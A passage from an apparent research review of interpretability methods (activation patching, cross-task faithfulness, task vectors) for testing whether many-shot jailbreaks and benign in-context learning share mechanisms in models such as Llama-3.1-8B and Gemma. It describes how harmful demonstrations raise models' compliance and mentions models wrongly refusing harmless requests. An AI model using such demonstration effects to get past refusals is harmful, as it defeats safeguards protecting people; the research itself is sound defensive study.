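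GPT-OSS-20B is a partial exception. It gave misaligned answers to 20.3% of financial prompts that told it to continue the pattern, and to none with neutral wording. Its weights are open, and Liu and colleagues used it for their own analysis of activations. But because the effect appeared only when the prompt told the model to continue the pattern, any components that matter for it might be involved in following instructions. GPT-OSS also responded least to harmful demonstrations among the models Dai and Patel tested, so a model that is susceptible to one kind of harmful prompt can evidently resist another.

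Many-shot jailbreaking and misalignment from narrow demonstrations may not share a mechanism. Many-shot jailbreaking gets stronger with more demonstrations, but in Liu and colleagues' test of prompt size, misalignment from financial demonstrations fell from about 40% with 2 to 8 examples to 7.8% with 64. They used only one set of examples, so the decline may come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt. Still, an internal study of GPT-OSS would be weak evidence about why Gemini gives reckless advice, and findings about either model would not necessarily explain a jailbreak in Llama.

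A more promising approach is to run the comparison between demonstrations and documents on an open model that already responds to harmful demonstrations, such as Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher could give the model the same harmful requests and answers either as past conversation turns or as documents, then measure its compliance with a new harmful request. If compliance rose only in the conversation format, experiments on activations could use two prompts that contain the same harmful text but produce different behaviour.

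### Consequences for the three hypotheses

The behavioural results rule out some simple versions of each hypothesis about mechanisms, but leave all three possible.

The one-mechanism hypothesis can't take the form of a general tendency to answer that grows equally with every helpful reply in the prompt. Llama, Gemma and OLMo all contradict that version, even with matched rewrites. But shared components can carry different content. In the toy model from Anil and colleagues, one attention head averages what it reads from the demonstrations. If each harmful demonstration writes a vector $v_h$ and each benign one writes $v_b$, the head's output is

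$$\frac{N_h v_h + N_b v_b}{N_h + N_b}$$

Adding benign demonstrations reduces the weight on $v_h$, so one shared head could produce the dilution in Llama and Gemma. That head would need to attend more to recent demonstrations to produce the order effect, since a plain average does not depend on order.

Most of Llama's refusals copied the neutral label, so in that model the refusal-gate hypothesis can't assume a gate that blocks all influence from the demonstrations. A gate that blocks only the harmful answer and leaves the format alone would fit this result. A single mechanism would also fit, if the label is easier to learn because no trained habit opposes it. For Gemma, a gate that controls the whole response remains possible but isn't well established.

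In Gemini, the same harmful text had almost no effect when presented as a document, so a separate harmful mechanism can't simply produce harmful behaviour whenever the model reads harmful text. It would also have to respond to signs that the model should continue the behaviour. None of the output tests requires such a mechanism, because shared components that distinguish examples from reference material could give the same results.

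Llama-3.1-8B is the best of these models for the internal experiments because its weights are open, harmful demonstrations change its compliance, and it shows benign learning and refusal in the same response. A researcher can compare prompts where it copies the label and refuses with prompts where it copies the label and complies, and look for the components whose activity differs.

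## Moving activations and components between harmful and benign runs

Many components will behave differently when a model complies than when it refuses, but most of them may not influence the outcome. Activation patching tests for influence directly by copying a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes.

### Three runs and one fraction

Zhang and Nanda explain the method with a question about landmarks.

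1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model now leans towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark that affects the answer. Recovery, $(\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}) / (\text{clean} - \text{corrupted})$, puts the patched run on a scale where the corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1. It is negative if the patch moves the output further from the clean run, and above 1 if the patched run overshoots the clean one.

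Patching can only find components that handle what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of asking which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between these prompts finds components that process the person, but not those that identify the answer as a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

The same limitation applies to jailbreaks. If the clean prompt has harmful demonstrations and the corrupted one has benign demonstrations, patching will find components that distinguish the two and miss any learning mechanisms they share. Each kind of learning therefore needs its own pair of prompts. For harmful learning, the clean prompt could pair harmful requests with answers, and the corrupted prompt could pair the same requests with refusals of equal length. Those refusals also teach the model to refuse, so the experiment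 is worth repeating with neutral filler in the corrupted prompt.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its tokens' internal representations. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar tokens instead, because noise can put the model in a state it doesn't normally enter. In their John and Mary task, noise made a head that normally helps with the answer appear to hurt it.

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give very different results. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings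 the behaviour back, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

A refusal gate could easily create the first situation. Suppose a model complies only if some heads implement the learned behavior and a separate refusal process is off. Restoring only those heads would leave the refusal process on, so recovery would be low. A researcher who used only denoising could wrongly conclude that the heads don't matter for harmful learning, whereas noising would show that they are necessary.

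### The transfer table

To compare harmful and benign in-context learning, a researcher patches activations from a clean run (the donor) into a corrupted run (the recipient). The researcher tests all four combinations of harmful or benign donor with harmful or benign recipient.

| | Harmful recipient | Benign recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful donor** | Own-kind: how much these heads can restore | Cross-kind: can harmful learning replace benign learning? |
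| **Benign donor** | Cross-kind: can benign learning replace harmful learning? | Own-kind: how much these heads can restore |

The own-kind donor should use different demonstrations from the recipient's clean prompt. Otherwise the own-kind patch would restore that prompt's exact words and topics, which a cross-kind patch can't do, and the resulting gap between the two patches could be mistaken for an effect of harm.

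Comparisons within a column are safest because the cells share a recipient, an outcome measure and a clean-corrupted gap. Ceiling and floor effects can distort comparisons between columns, as they can in any comparison of two tasks.

### Same content or same parts

A researcher can move either activations or a list of components between tasks. **Moving activations** means copying a head's output values from one task into a run of the other, which tests whether the content of those activations is interchangeable. **Moving the list of components** means selecting the heads that mattered in one task and patching those same heads in the other. The clean and corrupted runs both come from the recipient task, and the list only determines which heads receive clean values. This tests whether both tasks depend on the same heads.

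Suppose the same ten heads carry the task information when a model translates into French and when it gives antonyms. A researcher takes their activations from a translation run and patches them into a corrupted antonym run that ends with "hot". The model might answer "chaud", which is wrong for the antonym task, so recovery is about zero. If the researcher instead restores those ten heads to their values from a clean antonym run, the model answers "cold". The two tasks therefore pass the test for shared components but fail the test for interchangeable activations.

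Transfer can also succeed when the two tasks use different heads. All heads add to the same residual stream, so a donor's activations may push the recipient towards the right answer through a head that the recipient task doesn't normally use. Successful transfer therefore shows that later layers can use the content, but not that both tasks get it from the same heads.

A translation task and a jailbreak teach different responses, so moving activations between them would probably fail even if both used the same heads. The comparison is fairer when both kinds of demonstration teach the same response rule. For example, the benign demonstrations can answer harmless requests that sound dangerous and that the model wrongly refuses. Both sets then teach the model to answer where it would normally refuse, but only one is harmful.

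This match isn't perfect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that refusals of benign requests lie along a different direction from refusals of harmful ones, so a failed transfer might reflect two kinds of refusal rather than two kinds of learning. Testing a rule unrelated to refusal, such as ending with a one-line summary, helps tell these explanations apart. If learning the summary rule transfers between harmful and benign prompts but learning to comply doesn't, the difference probably has more to do with refusal than with how the model learns from harmful text.

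### Two tasks that share most of their heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that different tasks can use the same parts of a model. It compares how GPT2-Medium, a model from 2019, performs the John and Mary task and a task about coloured objects. In the coloured objects task, the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil and a black necklace, and asks for the colour of one of them.

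They used path patching, which lets a change in one component reach only chosen later components. Working backwards from the output, they found the heads with the largest direct effect on it, then the heads that influenced those, and so on. When they kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, the two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads (78%). In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover" heads copy the answer. The tasks differ mainly in the heads between these. In the John and Mary task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while in the colour task other heads point them towards the right object.

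GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one other head from the John and Mary task to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the John and Mary circuit. The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so the model didn't get better at finding the answer by itself. But the experiment shows that the mover heads respond to inhibition in the same way in both tasks, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap.

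Not every pair of tasks overlaps this much, either. A task about choosing a later year shared only 3 of its 18 components with the John and Mary task, and one about capital cities shared 4 of its 16.

The overlap was smaller in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Yet several of the heads found on the John and Mary task in GPT2-XL also acted as mover heads on the colour task. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more paths through the network, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads. Low overlap between harmful and benign learning in an eight-billion-parameter model would therefore be weak evidence for two mechanisms. The researcher would also need to check whether the different heads perform the same function.

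### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

Counting shared heads treats them all as equally important. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares such counts with a direct test of whether the components used for one task can perform another.

They worked with circuits, which are sets of components and connections that are enough to perform a task. To test the circuit from task B on task A, they ran the model on a clean prompt from A, left the connections in B's circuit alone, and gave every other connection its value from a corrupted prompt, also from A. Cross-task faithfulness is the recovery that results:

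$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_{A \leftarrow B} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$m$ is performance on task A, and $m_{A \leftarrow B}$ is that performance when only B's circuit receives clean values. The calculation uses no activations from task B, so it tests whether the tasks share components, not whether the content of their activations is interchangeable.

Hanna and colleagues ran this test on nine simple tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they found with at least 85% faithfulness on that task. Across pairs of tasks, faithfulness correlated with overlap at 0.86 for shared components and 0.83 for shared connections. Much of that correlation comes from pairs of nearly identical circuits, which work on each other's tasks, and pairs with almost nothing in common, which rarely do.

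When component overlap was intermediate, it did not reliably predict whether two circuits would work on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had an overlap of 0.58 (the number of components they shared divided by the number in either). The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit achieved only 0.20 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of a number task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other version.

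A circuit can fail because of missing connections even when it has nearly all the right components. For the John and Mary task, an automated method found a circuit with at least 90% of the components that earlier researchers had identified by hand, but its faithfulness was 0%. A study reporting 90% overlap between harmful and benign heads would need a faithfulness test like this one before claiming a shared mechanism.

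A refusal gate complicates the test. If a researcher runs the benign circuit on a harmful task, every component outside that circuit, including those that control refusal, receives corrupted values. The model may then refuse even if harmful and benign learning share all their learning heads. A refusal gate therefore allows high recovery at benign heads only if the patch leaves refusal free to change. To check for a gate, the researcher can add the refusal components to the benign circuit and repeat the test. A large rise in faithfulness would be consistent with a gate, provided that adding an equal number of other components doesn't produce the same rise.

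### Separating ability from surface form

Two tasks may share a circuit because they need the same ability or just because their prompts look alike. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, built control tasks to separate these explanations. They mainly asked whether models use different parts for language and arithmetic, as human brains largely seem to.

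In one control, the model solved the same sums in digits or in words, which changed the surface form but not the ability being tested. In another, it saw the same expressions but only had to spell them out, which required a different ability. The comparison also included several language tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, in which the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

Kisako and colleagues used 500 pairs of prompts per task and five open models. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections with the highest estimated importance, then calculated cross-task faithfulness. The table shows their scores for Qwen3-8B, each as a percentage of the score for the target task's own circuit.

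| Circuit from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sums in digits** | 100% | 93% | 41% | −1% |
| **Sums in words** | 102% | 100% | 58% | −1% |
| **Spelling out** | 80% | 74% | 100% | 9% |
| **Subject-verb agreement** | 40% | 40% | 6% | 100% |

The circuits for sums in digits and in words are almost interchangeable, so the form of the numbers matters little. The circuit for sums in digits does much worse at spelling out the same expressions, which suggests that the same input text isn't enough to produce the same circuit. But the spelling circuit reaches 80% on sums. Kisako and colleagues think this is because a circuit fixed at 2.5% of connections includes some that spelling doesn't need. When they used the smallest circuit that exceeded 85% faithfulness for each task, the spelling circuits transferred less well.

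They conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits. The arithmetic circuits support this, since they recover almost nothing on agreement. The agreement circuit's 40% on arithmetic is harder to reconcile with this conclusion, and the other language circuits reach between 33% and 48% on sums in digits. Some connections may be useful for almost any task. Testing random circuits of the same size, or circuits from several unrelated tasks, would help show how much of the 40% is specific to agreement.

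Tests of harmful learning need both types of control. A researcher could change the surface but keep the ability by rewriting the harmful demonstrations in another language or format. The other control would use the same harmful requests but change the ability, with demonstrations that teach the model to label each request by topic. If the circuit for harmful compliance works on the rewritten prompts but fails on the labelling task, it probably does more than respond to harmful text.

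### Controls for the donor

Patching activations from one run into another may work for reasons unrelated to the learned rule. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses two negative controls that suit the harmful-benign comparison.

In Wessel's task, each demonstration is a pattern of three arbitrary words. The third word repeats the first under one rule (ABA) and the second under the other (ABB). The circuit has three stages. Some heads convert words into abstract roles, others apply the rule to those roles, and retrieval heads fetch the answer word. Wessel took activations from prompts with ten demonstrations and patched them into prompts with one or none. With one demonstration, patching all three stages raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2-2B on the ABA rule from 17% to 88%. With none, only the last two stages could be patched, because the first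 acts on the demonstrations, and accuracy rose from 1% to 56%.

The **shuffled-token donor** follows the same rule as the recipient but uses entirely different words, so anything that transfers from it can't depend on shared words. Wessel used this control on the heads that apply the rule. In Gemma with one demonstration, patching these heads from a matching donor raised accuracy from 17% to 71%. Patching them from a shuffled donor raised it to 54%, which preserved about 69% of the gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, both donors raised accuracy to 83%.

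For the **random-head control**, Wessel patched the same number of heads from outside the circuit. In Gemma with one demonstration, accuracy fell to 9%. In Llama it rose from 59.5% to 66.5%. With 200 prompts, this 7-point rise may be noise, but a real effect should still be larger.

The 88% figure is weaker evidence than the shuffled-donor result that the rule itself transfers, because the patch includes the retrieval heads. These can carry the answer word, and patching them alone raised accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that simply supplying the answer would have raised accuracy to the 99% that the model achieves with ten demonstrations, but a patch that supplied it through only some of the model's heads could also fall short of 99%. The shuffled donors avoid this problem.

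In a jailbreak experiment, the equivalent of a shuffled donor would demonstrate the same response rule with requests on other subjects and end with a different test request. The random heads should come from the same layers as the heads under study, because patches in early and late layers can have very different effects.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The recipient is a harmful prompt, and the outcome is a logit difference that rises as the model favours compliance over refusal. The own-kind and cross-kind donors contain demonstrations of the same rule, and the control patch uses random heads.

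| Run | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0.5 | 0 |
| Own-kind patch | 3.3 | 0.80 |
| Cross-kind patch | 2.6 | 0.60 |
| Control patch | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The clean-corrupted gap is 3.5. The cross-kind patch closes 2.1 of it, which is a recovery of 0.60. Even the control achieves 0.10, so the researcher subtracts that from both of the other recoveries before comparing them:

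$$\frac{0.60 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} \approx 0.71$$

After subtracting the control recovery, the benign donor restores 71% as much as the harmful one. The subtraction matters more when the control recovery is high. If it were 0.50, the same two patches would give a ratio of only 33%.

To interpret a figure of 71%, the researcher needs the same ratio for pairs of benign tasks that share a response rule, because 71% doesn't mean that 71% of the mechanism is shared. The figure needs explaining if the benign ratios are around 95%, but not if they are also around 70%. To get a confidence interval, the researcher should recalculate the whole ratio for each resample.

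### Patches that carry the answer or a tendency to comply

If the donor and recipient end with the same harmful request, the donor's activations may already contain the start of an answer. High recovery then shows that the model can continue that answer, but not how it learned to comply. Using a different request in the donor mostly solves this problem.

A general tendency to comply is harder to remove. At the last token of the prompt, a benign donor's activations may reflect that the model is about to answer *something*. Patching them into a harmful run could raise compliance even if the model learned nothing from the demonstrations. The best check is a donor run without demonstrations, in which the model reads filler of equal length and then a harmless request that it readily answers. If this donor raises harmful compliance as much as the benign donor does, little of the transfer comes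 from in-context learning.

The researcher should also check what else the patch changes. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) evaluated four methods that adjust activations to make models refuse jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they tested 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. Methods that worked well on the harmful variants could also make the model refuse many of the harmless prompts, even when its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

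A patch that pushes the model towards compliance could have equally broad effects. Unanswerable questions are one useful test, because chat models also decline those. If the patch makes the model answer them too, it probably carries a general tendency to comply rather than a lesson about harmful requests.

### Transfer in one direction

The category circuit worked much better on the capital task than the capital circuit did on the category task, and the agreement circuit worked better on sums than the arithmetic circuit did on agreement. Averaging the two directions would have hidden both differences. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studied choices between short-term and long-term options, analysed each direction of patching separately for this reason.

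If harmful learning uses the same heads as benign learning plus some that overcome refusal, the harmful circuit should work on benign tasks, but the benign circuit should not be enough for harmful ones. This one-way transfer would fit a shared mechanism with a refusal gate better than two separate mechanisms, which should transfer poorly in both directions.

Simpler explanations, such as circuit size, need to be ruled out first. Hanna and colleagues point out that the category circuit was much larger than the others, so it was more likely to contain the components needed for another task. Comparing harmful and benign circuits of equal size removes that advantage.

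The model may also lean towards one of the outcomes from the start. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) used prompts that a small Qwen model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes falsely. Patching an activation from a false run into a correct one led to a false answer in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse patch produced a correct answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that false answers are easy to trigger and hard to correct.

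But when Akarlar ran the prompts again without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. The model was already inclined to get these prompts wrong, so almost any disturbance to a correct run might have led to a false answer. Akarlar's donor controls covered only attempts to repair false runs. Models are similarly inclined to refuse harmful requests, so breaking compliance may be much easier than creating it. Each direction therefore needs its own controls.

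### Small gaps between the clean and corrupted runs

Recovery is unreliable when the gap is small. Wessel had a related problem in Qwen3-4B, where patching the rule-applying heads raised accuracy on one rule by only about 7 points from zero. Wessel judged the comparison of matching and shuffled donors uninformative for that rule and reported the other rule instead.

Averaging recovery ratios over prompts can make this worse. Suppose a patch closes 2.0 of a 4.0 gap on one prompt, and on another the gap is 0.1 and the score happens to rise by 0.2. The recoveries are 0.5 and 2.0, which average 1.25, so the patch seems to restore more than the whole gap. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 2.2 / 4.1, or about 0.54. Kisako and colleagues average the ratio over prompts and warn that small gaps can inflate it. Hanna and colleagues average before dividing, which is safer.

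Limiting every recovery score to the range from 0 to 1 would hide the extreme ratios that small gaps produce. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, left its recovery scores unlimited and checked that no gap was smaller than one millionth. That check prevents division by almost zero, but a gap of 0.01 would pass it and still produce extreme ratios. It is better to set a meaningful minimum gap in advance, apply it before seeing any patched results, and report the raw scores next to the recoveries.

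### Long answers

Patching usually changes one position and scores the next token, but a harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and a model can begin to comply and then refuse. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that measures based on individual tokens are often too narrow for behaviour such as following instructions, because they may not show whether the model has formed and maintained the state that produces the behaviour.

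Scoring only the first token can make a circuit seem to transfer between tasks when it doesn't. One of Kisako and colleagues' tasks asks which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, so for 6 + 2 × 5 the answer is "2 * 5". In Qwen3-8B, when only the first token counted, the circuits for three language tasks scored 54% to 61% as high on this task as its own circuit did. All three did worse when Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer. A circuit from a benign task could likewise appear to work on a jailbreak because it produces a cooperative first word.

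A complete answer is easy to score if the researcher writes it in advance. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* adds up the log-probability of each token in an answer, given the tokens before it, and compares the totals for two answers. For a jailbreak, the two could be a compliant answer and a refusal. Kisako and colleagues instead average the log-probabilities over tokens, so the longer answer doesn't dominate the comparison.

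This measures the whole answer, but the patch may still be too brief to control it. Akarlar tried patching over several generated tokens. Patching one step corrected 12.5% of false runs, and patching four steps corrected 33.3%. The difference could be noise, because each condition had only 24 trials and the same one-step patch succeeded in 29.2% of trials in another of Akarlar's experiments.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction following, instead patched every position in the prompt and then let the model write up to 4,096 tokens. The generated tokens can attend to the patched positions, so the patch can influence the whole answer. However, replacing the entire residual stream at every position is close to giving the model the clean prompt, so high recovery would be unsurprising. Patching only selected heads at those positions is a better test of whether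 those heads matter, if the donor and recipient prompts are aligned token by token.

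## Comparing task vectors from harmful and benign demonstrations

A task vector is a single vector, taken from a model's activations, that represents the task in the demonstrations. A researcher can add it to a prompt of any length or compare it directly with a vector from other demonstrations. Patching selected heads throughout a prompt, by contrast, works only if the donor and recipient prompts line up token by token.

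### Two ways to extract a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, divide in-context learning into two steps. A learning step $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and a second step $f$ applies that vector to the query $x$:

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here $T$ is the whole transformer. Their prompts look like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and extraction takes three steps.

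1. Replace the real query with a dummy, such as "Plum", so that the vector can't contain information about the real one.
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model again on the real query and an arrow, without demonstrations, and overwrite the arrow's residual stream at layer $L$ with the saved vector.

Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by trying different layers on separate data. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, the procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector could also override demonstrations. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but the vector came from a task that changed them to the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

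Todd and colleagues build their function vector from attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They first average each head's output at the last token over a set $P_t$ of prompts that demonstrate task $t$:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then take a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, in which the answers are shuffled among the questions, and replace the head's output with that average. The head's causal indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

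$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = P\left(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}\right) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Averaging this effect over many prompts and tasks gives one score per head. The highest-scoring heads form a set $\mathcal{H}$, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{H}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Adding this vector to prompts without demonstrations raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average residual stream raised it only to 9.5%. (These figures cover only the queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations.)

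For jailbreaks, this method needs a different corruption and a different measure. If the answers were shuffled among harmful requests, the assistant in the prompt would still answer every request, so the corrupted prompt could still induce compliance. As in patching, it is better to replace the answers with refusals of equal length, and to measure a logit difference rather than a probability.

If a researcher sums one set of attention heads for the harmful vector and another for the benign one, the vectors may differ just because the heads do. It is better to use one set for both, average each head's output separately over harmful and benign runs, and compare the sums of those averages. Repeating this with heads found on harmful tasks shows whether the result depends on which heads were chosen.

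### Vectors for single prompts and single demonstrations

Todd and colleagues' vector is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show how much the prompts vary. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a vector for each prompt by summing the selected heads' outputs on that prompt alone. With many vectors from harmful prompts and many from benign ones, a researcher can estimate how noisy each kind is.

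They also extracted a vector for each demonstration, by letting the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. A weighted sum of these reproduced the vector of the full prompt closely:

$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector averaged at least 0.925. The weights depended on a demonstration's position and were the same for every prompt in a batch. Researchers could apply this method to prompts that mix harmful and benign demonstrations, to test whether the benign ones weaken a jailbreak by taking weight from the harmful ones. But Wang and colleagues used simple word tasks with 3 to 10 demonstrations, plus a small check with 20, so the sum might not match the real vector for 128 long dialogues.

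They also found that the function-vector heads attended more to demonstrations that clearly identified the task, which is a reason to expect unequal weights. In one set of ambiguous prompts, the clear demonstrations received 32% of the attention when demonstrations couldn't exchange information and 61% when they could. Harmful demonstrations could dominate a mixed prompt partly because they are less ambiguous about the rule than benign ones.

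### Subtracting what a head does on ordinary text

Some of a head's output has nothing to do with the demonstrations. A head may write much the same thing whenever the text reaches a colon, for instance. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, estimate this part from a large body of ordinary text and subtract it:

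$$r_{\ell j} = \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat{a}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\hat{a}_{\ell j}$ is the output they expect from the head at that token on ordinary text. They also choose heads by the length of $r_{\ell j}$, which needs no corrupted prompts. The table shows the share of queries that Gemma 2-2B answered correctly when they added each kind of vector and gave no demonstrations.

| Task | Heads chosen by causal effect: raw sum | Same heads, after subtraction | Heads chosen by deviation: raw sum | Same heads, after subtraction |
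|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Antonym** | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| **Capital city** | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| **Past tense** | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| **Language of a country** | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| **Currency** | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| **English to French** | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Subtraction helped on five tasks and made no difference on the sixth when the heads were chosen by causal effect. It never helped for the other heads. Subtraction is therefore worth trying, but it may not improve every vector.

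The two selection methods had only two or three of their ten heads in common, yet both produced good vectors for antonyms and the past tense. Mostly different sets of heads can evidently each provide a working vector for the same task, which is another reason not to infer two mechanisms from a low overlap between harmful and benign heads.

In a chat model, the last token before the reply is usually part of the chat format and rarely appears in ordinary text, so the expected output would have to come from ordinary conversations.

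### Why raw cosine similarity misleads

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two task vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a harmful and a benign vector share a component of length 3 that comes from the chat format, and each also has a part of length 1 that represents its task. The task parts are unrelated, so they are at right angles to each other and to the shared component. The dot product is then $3^2 = 9$, and each vector has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{10}$. The cosine is 9/10, or 0.90, which looks like strong evidence of a shared mechanism, but it falls to 0 when the shared component is removed.

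Real vectors can be just as misleading. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations between words, such as antonyms and translations, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine of 0.90 and clustered by format, not by relation. Open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal.

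The size of the shared component also depends on the model. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measured anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions, in twelve small models. Anisotropy ranged from 0.491 in one version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in Gemma-3 1B, on a scale where 1 is close to the maximum. A cosine of 0.8 could therefore be unusually high in one model and low in another.

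Format can also make related vectors look unrelated. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) used different types of prompt to extract vectors for the same behaviours from the same data, and the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If the harmful demonstrations are chat turns and the benign ones are lists of word pairs, a low cosine similarity may reflect only the difference in format.

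### Correcting the comparison

The comparison should subtract a format-only baseline from both task vectors. This baseline is a vector from prompts with the same chat format and length but no rule to learn, such as the neutral filler from the matched sets. Harmful, benign and baseline prompts should all end with requests drawn from the same pool. If harmful demonstrations always preceded a harmful request and benign ones a harmless request, the requests themselves would make the vectors differ.

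*From Stories to Features* (2026) supports this approach. It extracted vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts in several prompt formats and found that changing the format moved most of the vectors in similar ways. Ten directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the movement, in a space with thousands of dimensions. The movement varied somewhat between vectors, so one subtraction would remove much of the format effect but probably not all.

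Subtracting the same baseline from both vectors can introduce error, because a baseline estimated from a limited number of prompts contains noise, and the subtraction adds that noise to both vectors. If both vectors and the baseline are pure noise of equal size, the cosine between the vectors after subtraction is about 0.5. Estimating a separate baseline for each vector, from different prompts, prevents this shared noise.

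A cosine similarity of 0.45 between a harmful and a benign task vector means little unless we know how similar many pairs of benign task vectors are in the same model. The benign tasks should include some that require the model to go against its usual behavior, such as classifying with flipped labels.

The similarities between pairs of task vectors are not independent, because each task belongs to many pairs. A simple solution is to calculate each task's average similarity to all the others and rank the tasks by it. With ten benign tasks, a harmful task that was no different from the rest would have a 1 in 11 chance of having the lowest average. With 19, the chance would be 1 in 20.

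**Correct for noise.** Even two estimates of the same vector won't have a cosine of 1 if they come from different prompts. A researcher can measure this by splitting the prompts for one task into random halves, extracting a vector from each half and taking the cosine between them. This is the split-half reliability. If it is $\rho_h$ for the harmful vector and $\rho_b$ for the benign one, noise limits the expected cosine to about $\sqrt{\rho_h \rho_b}$, and the corrected value is

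$$c_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{c_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_h\,\rho_b}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the limit is $\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.65. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.45 by this limit gives a corrected value of about 0.69, so the similarity could be fairly high rather than moderate.

This calculation is right only if the 0.45 also came from vectors based on half the prompts. A vector based on all the prompts is less noisy and has a reliability of $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the half-sample reliability. The reliabilities then rise from 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.75 and 0.82, the limit rises to about 0.79, and the corrected cosine is about 0.57. Using the half-sample reliabilities for these vectors would overstate the similarity.

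The researcher has to subtract the baseline before calculating the reliabilities, because a shared format component also makes the two halves of one task look alike. The halves should also contain different demonstrations and test requests, or they will share some noise.

More demonstrations per prompt may also make the vectors more stable. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) extracted function vectors from LLaMA-2-7B with 4 to 10 demonstrations and found that the cosine similarity between vectors from neighbouring counts, such as 9 and 10, approached 1 as the count grew. If a benign vector came from 10 demonstrations and a harmful one from 128, differences between them could therefore come from stability as well as harmfulness.

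### Inject the vectors and score both kinds of task

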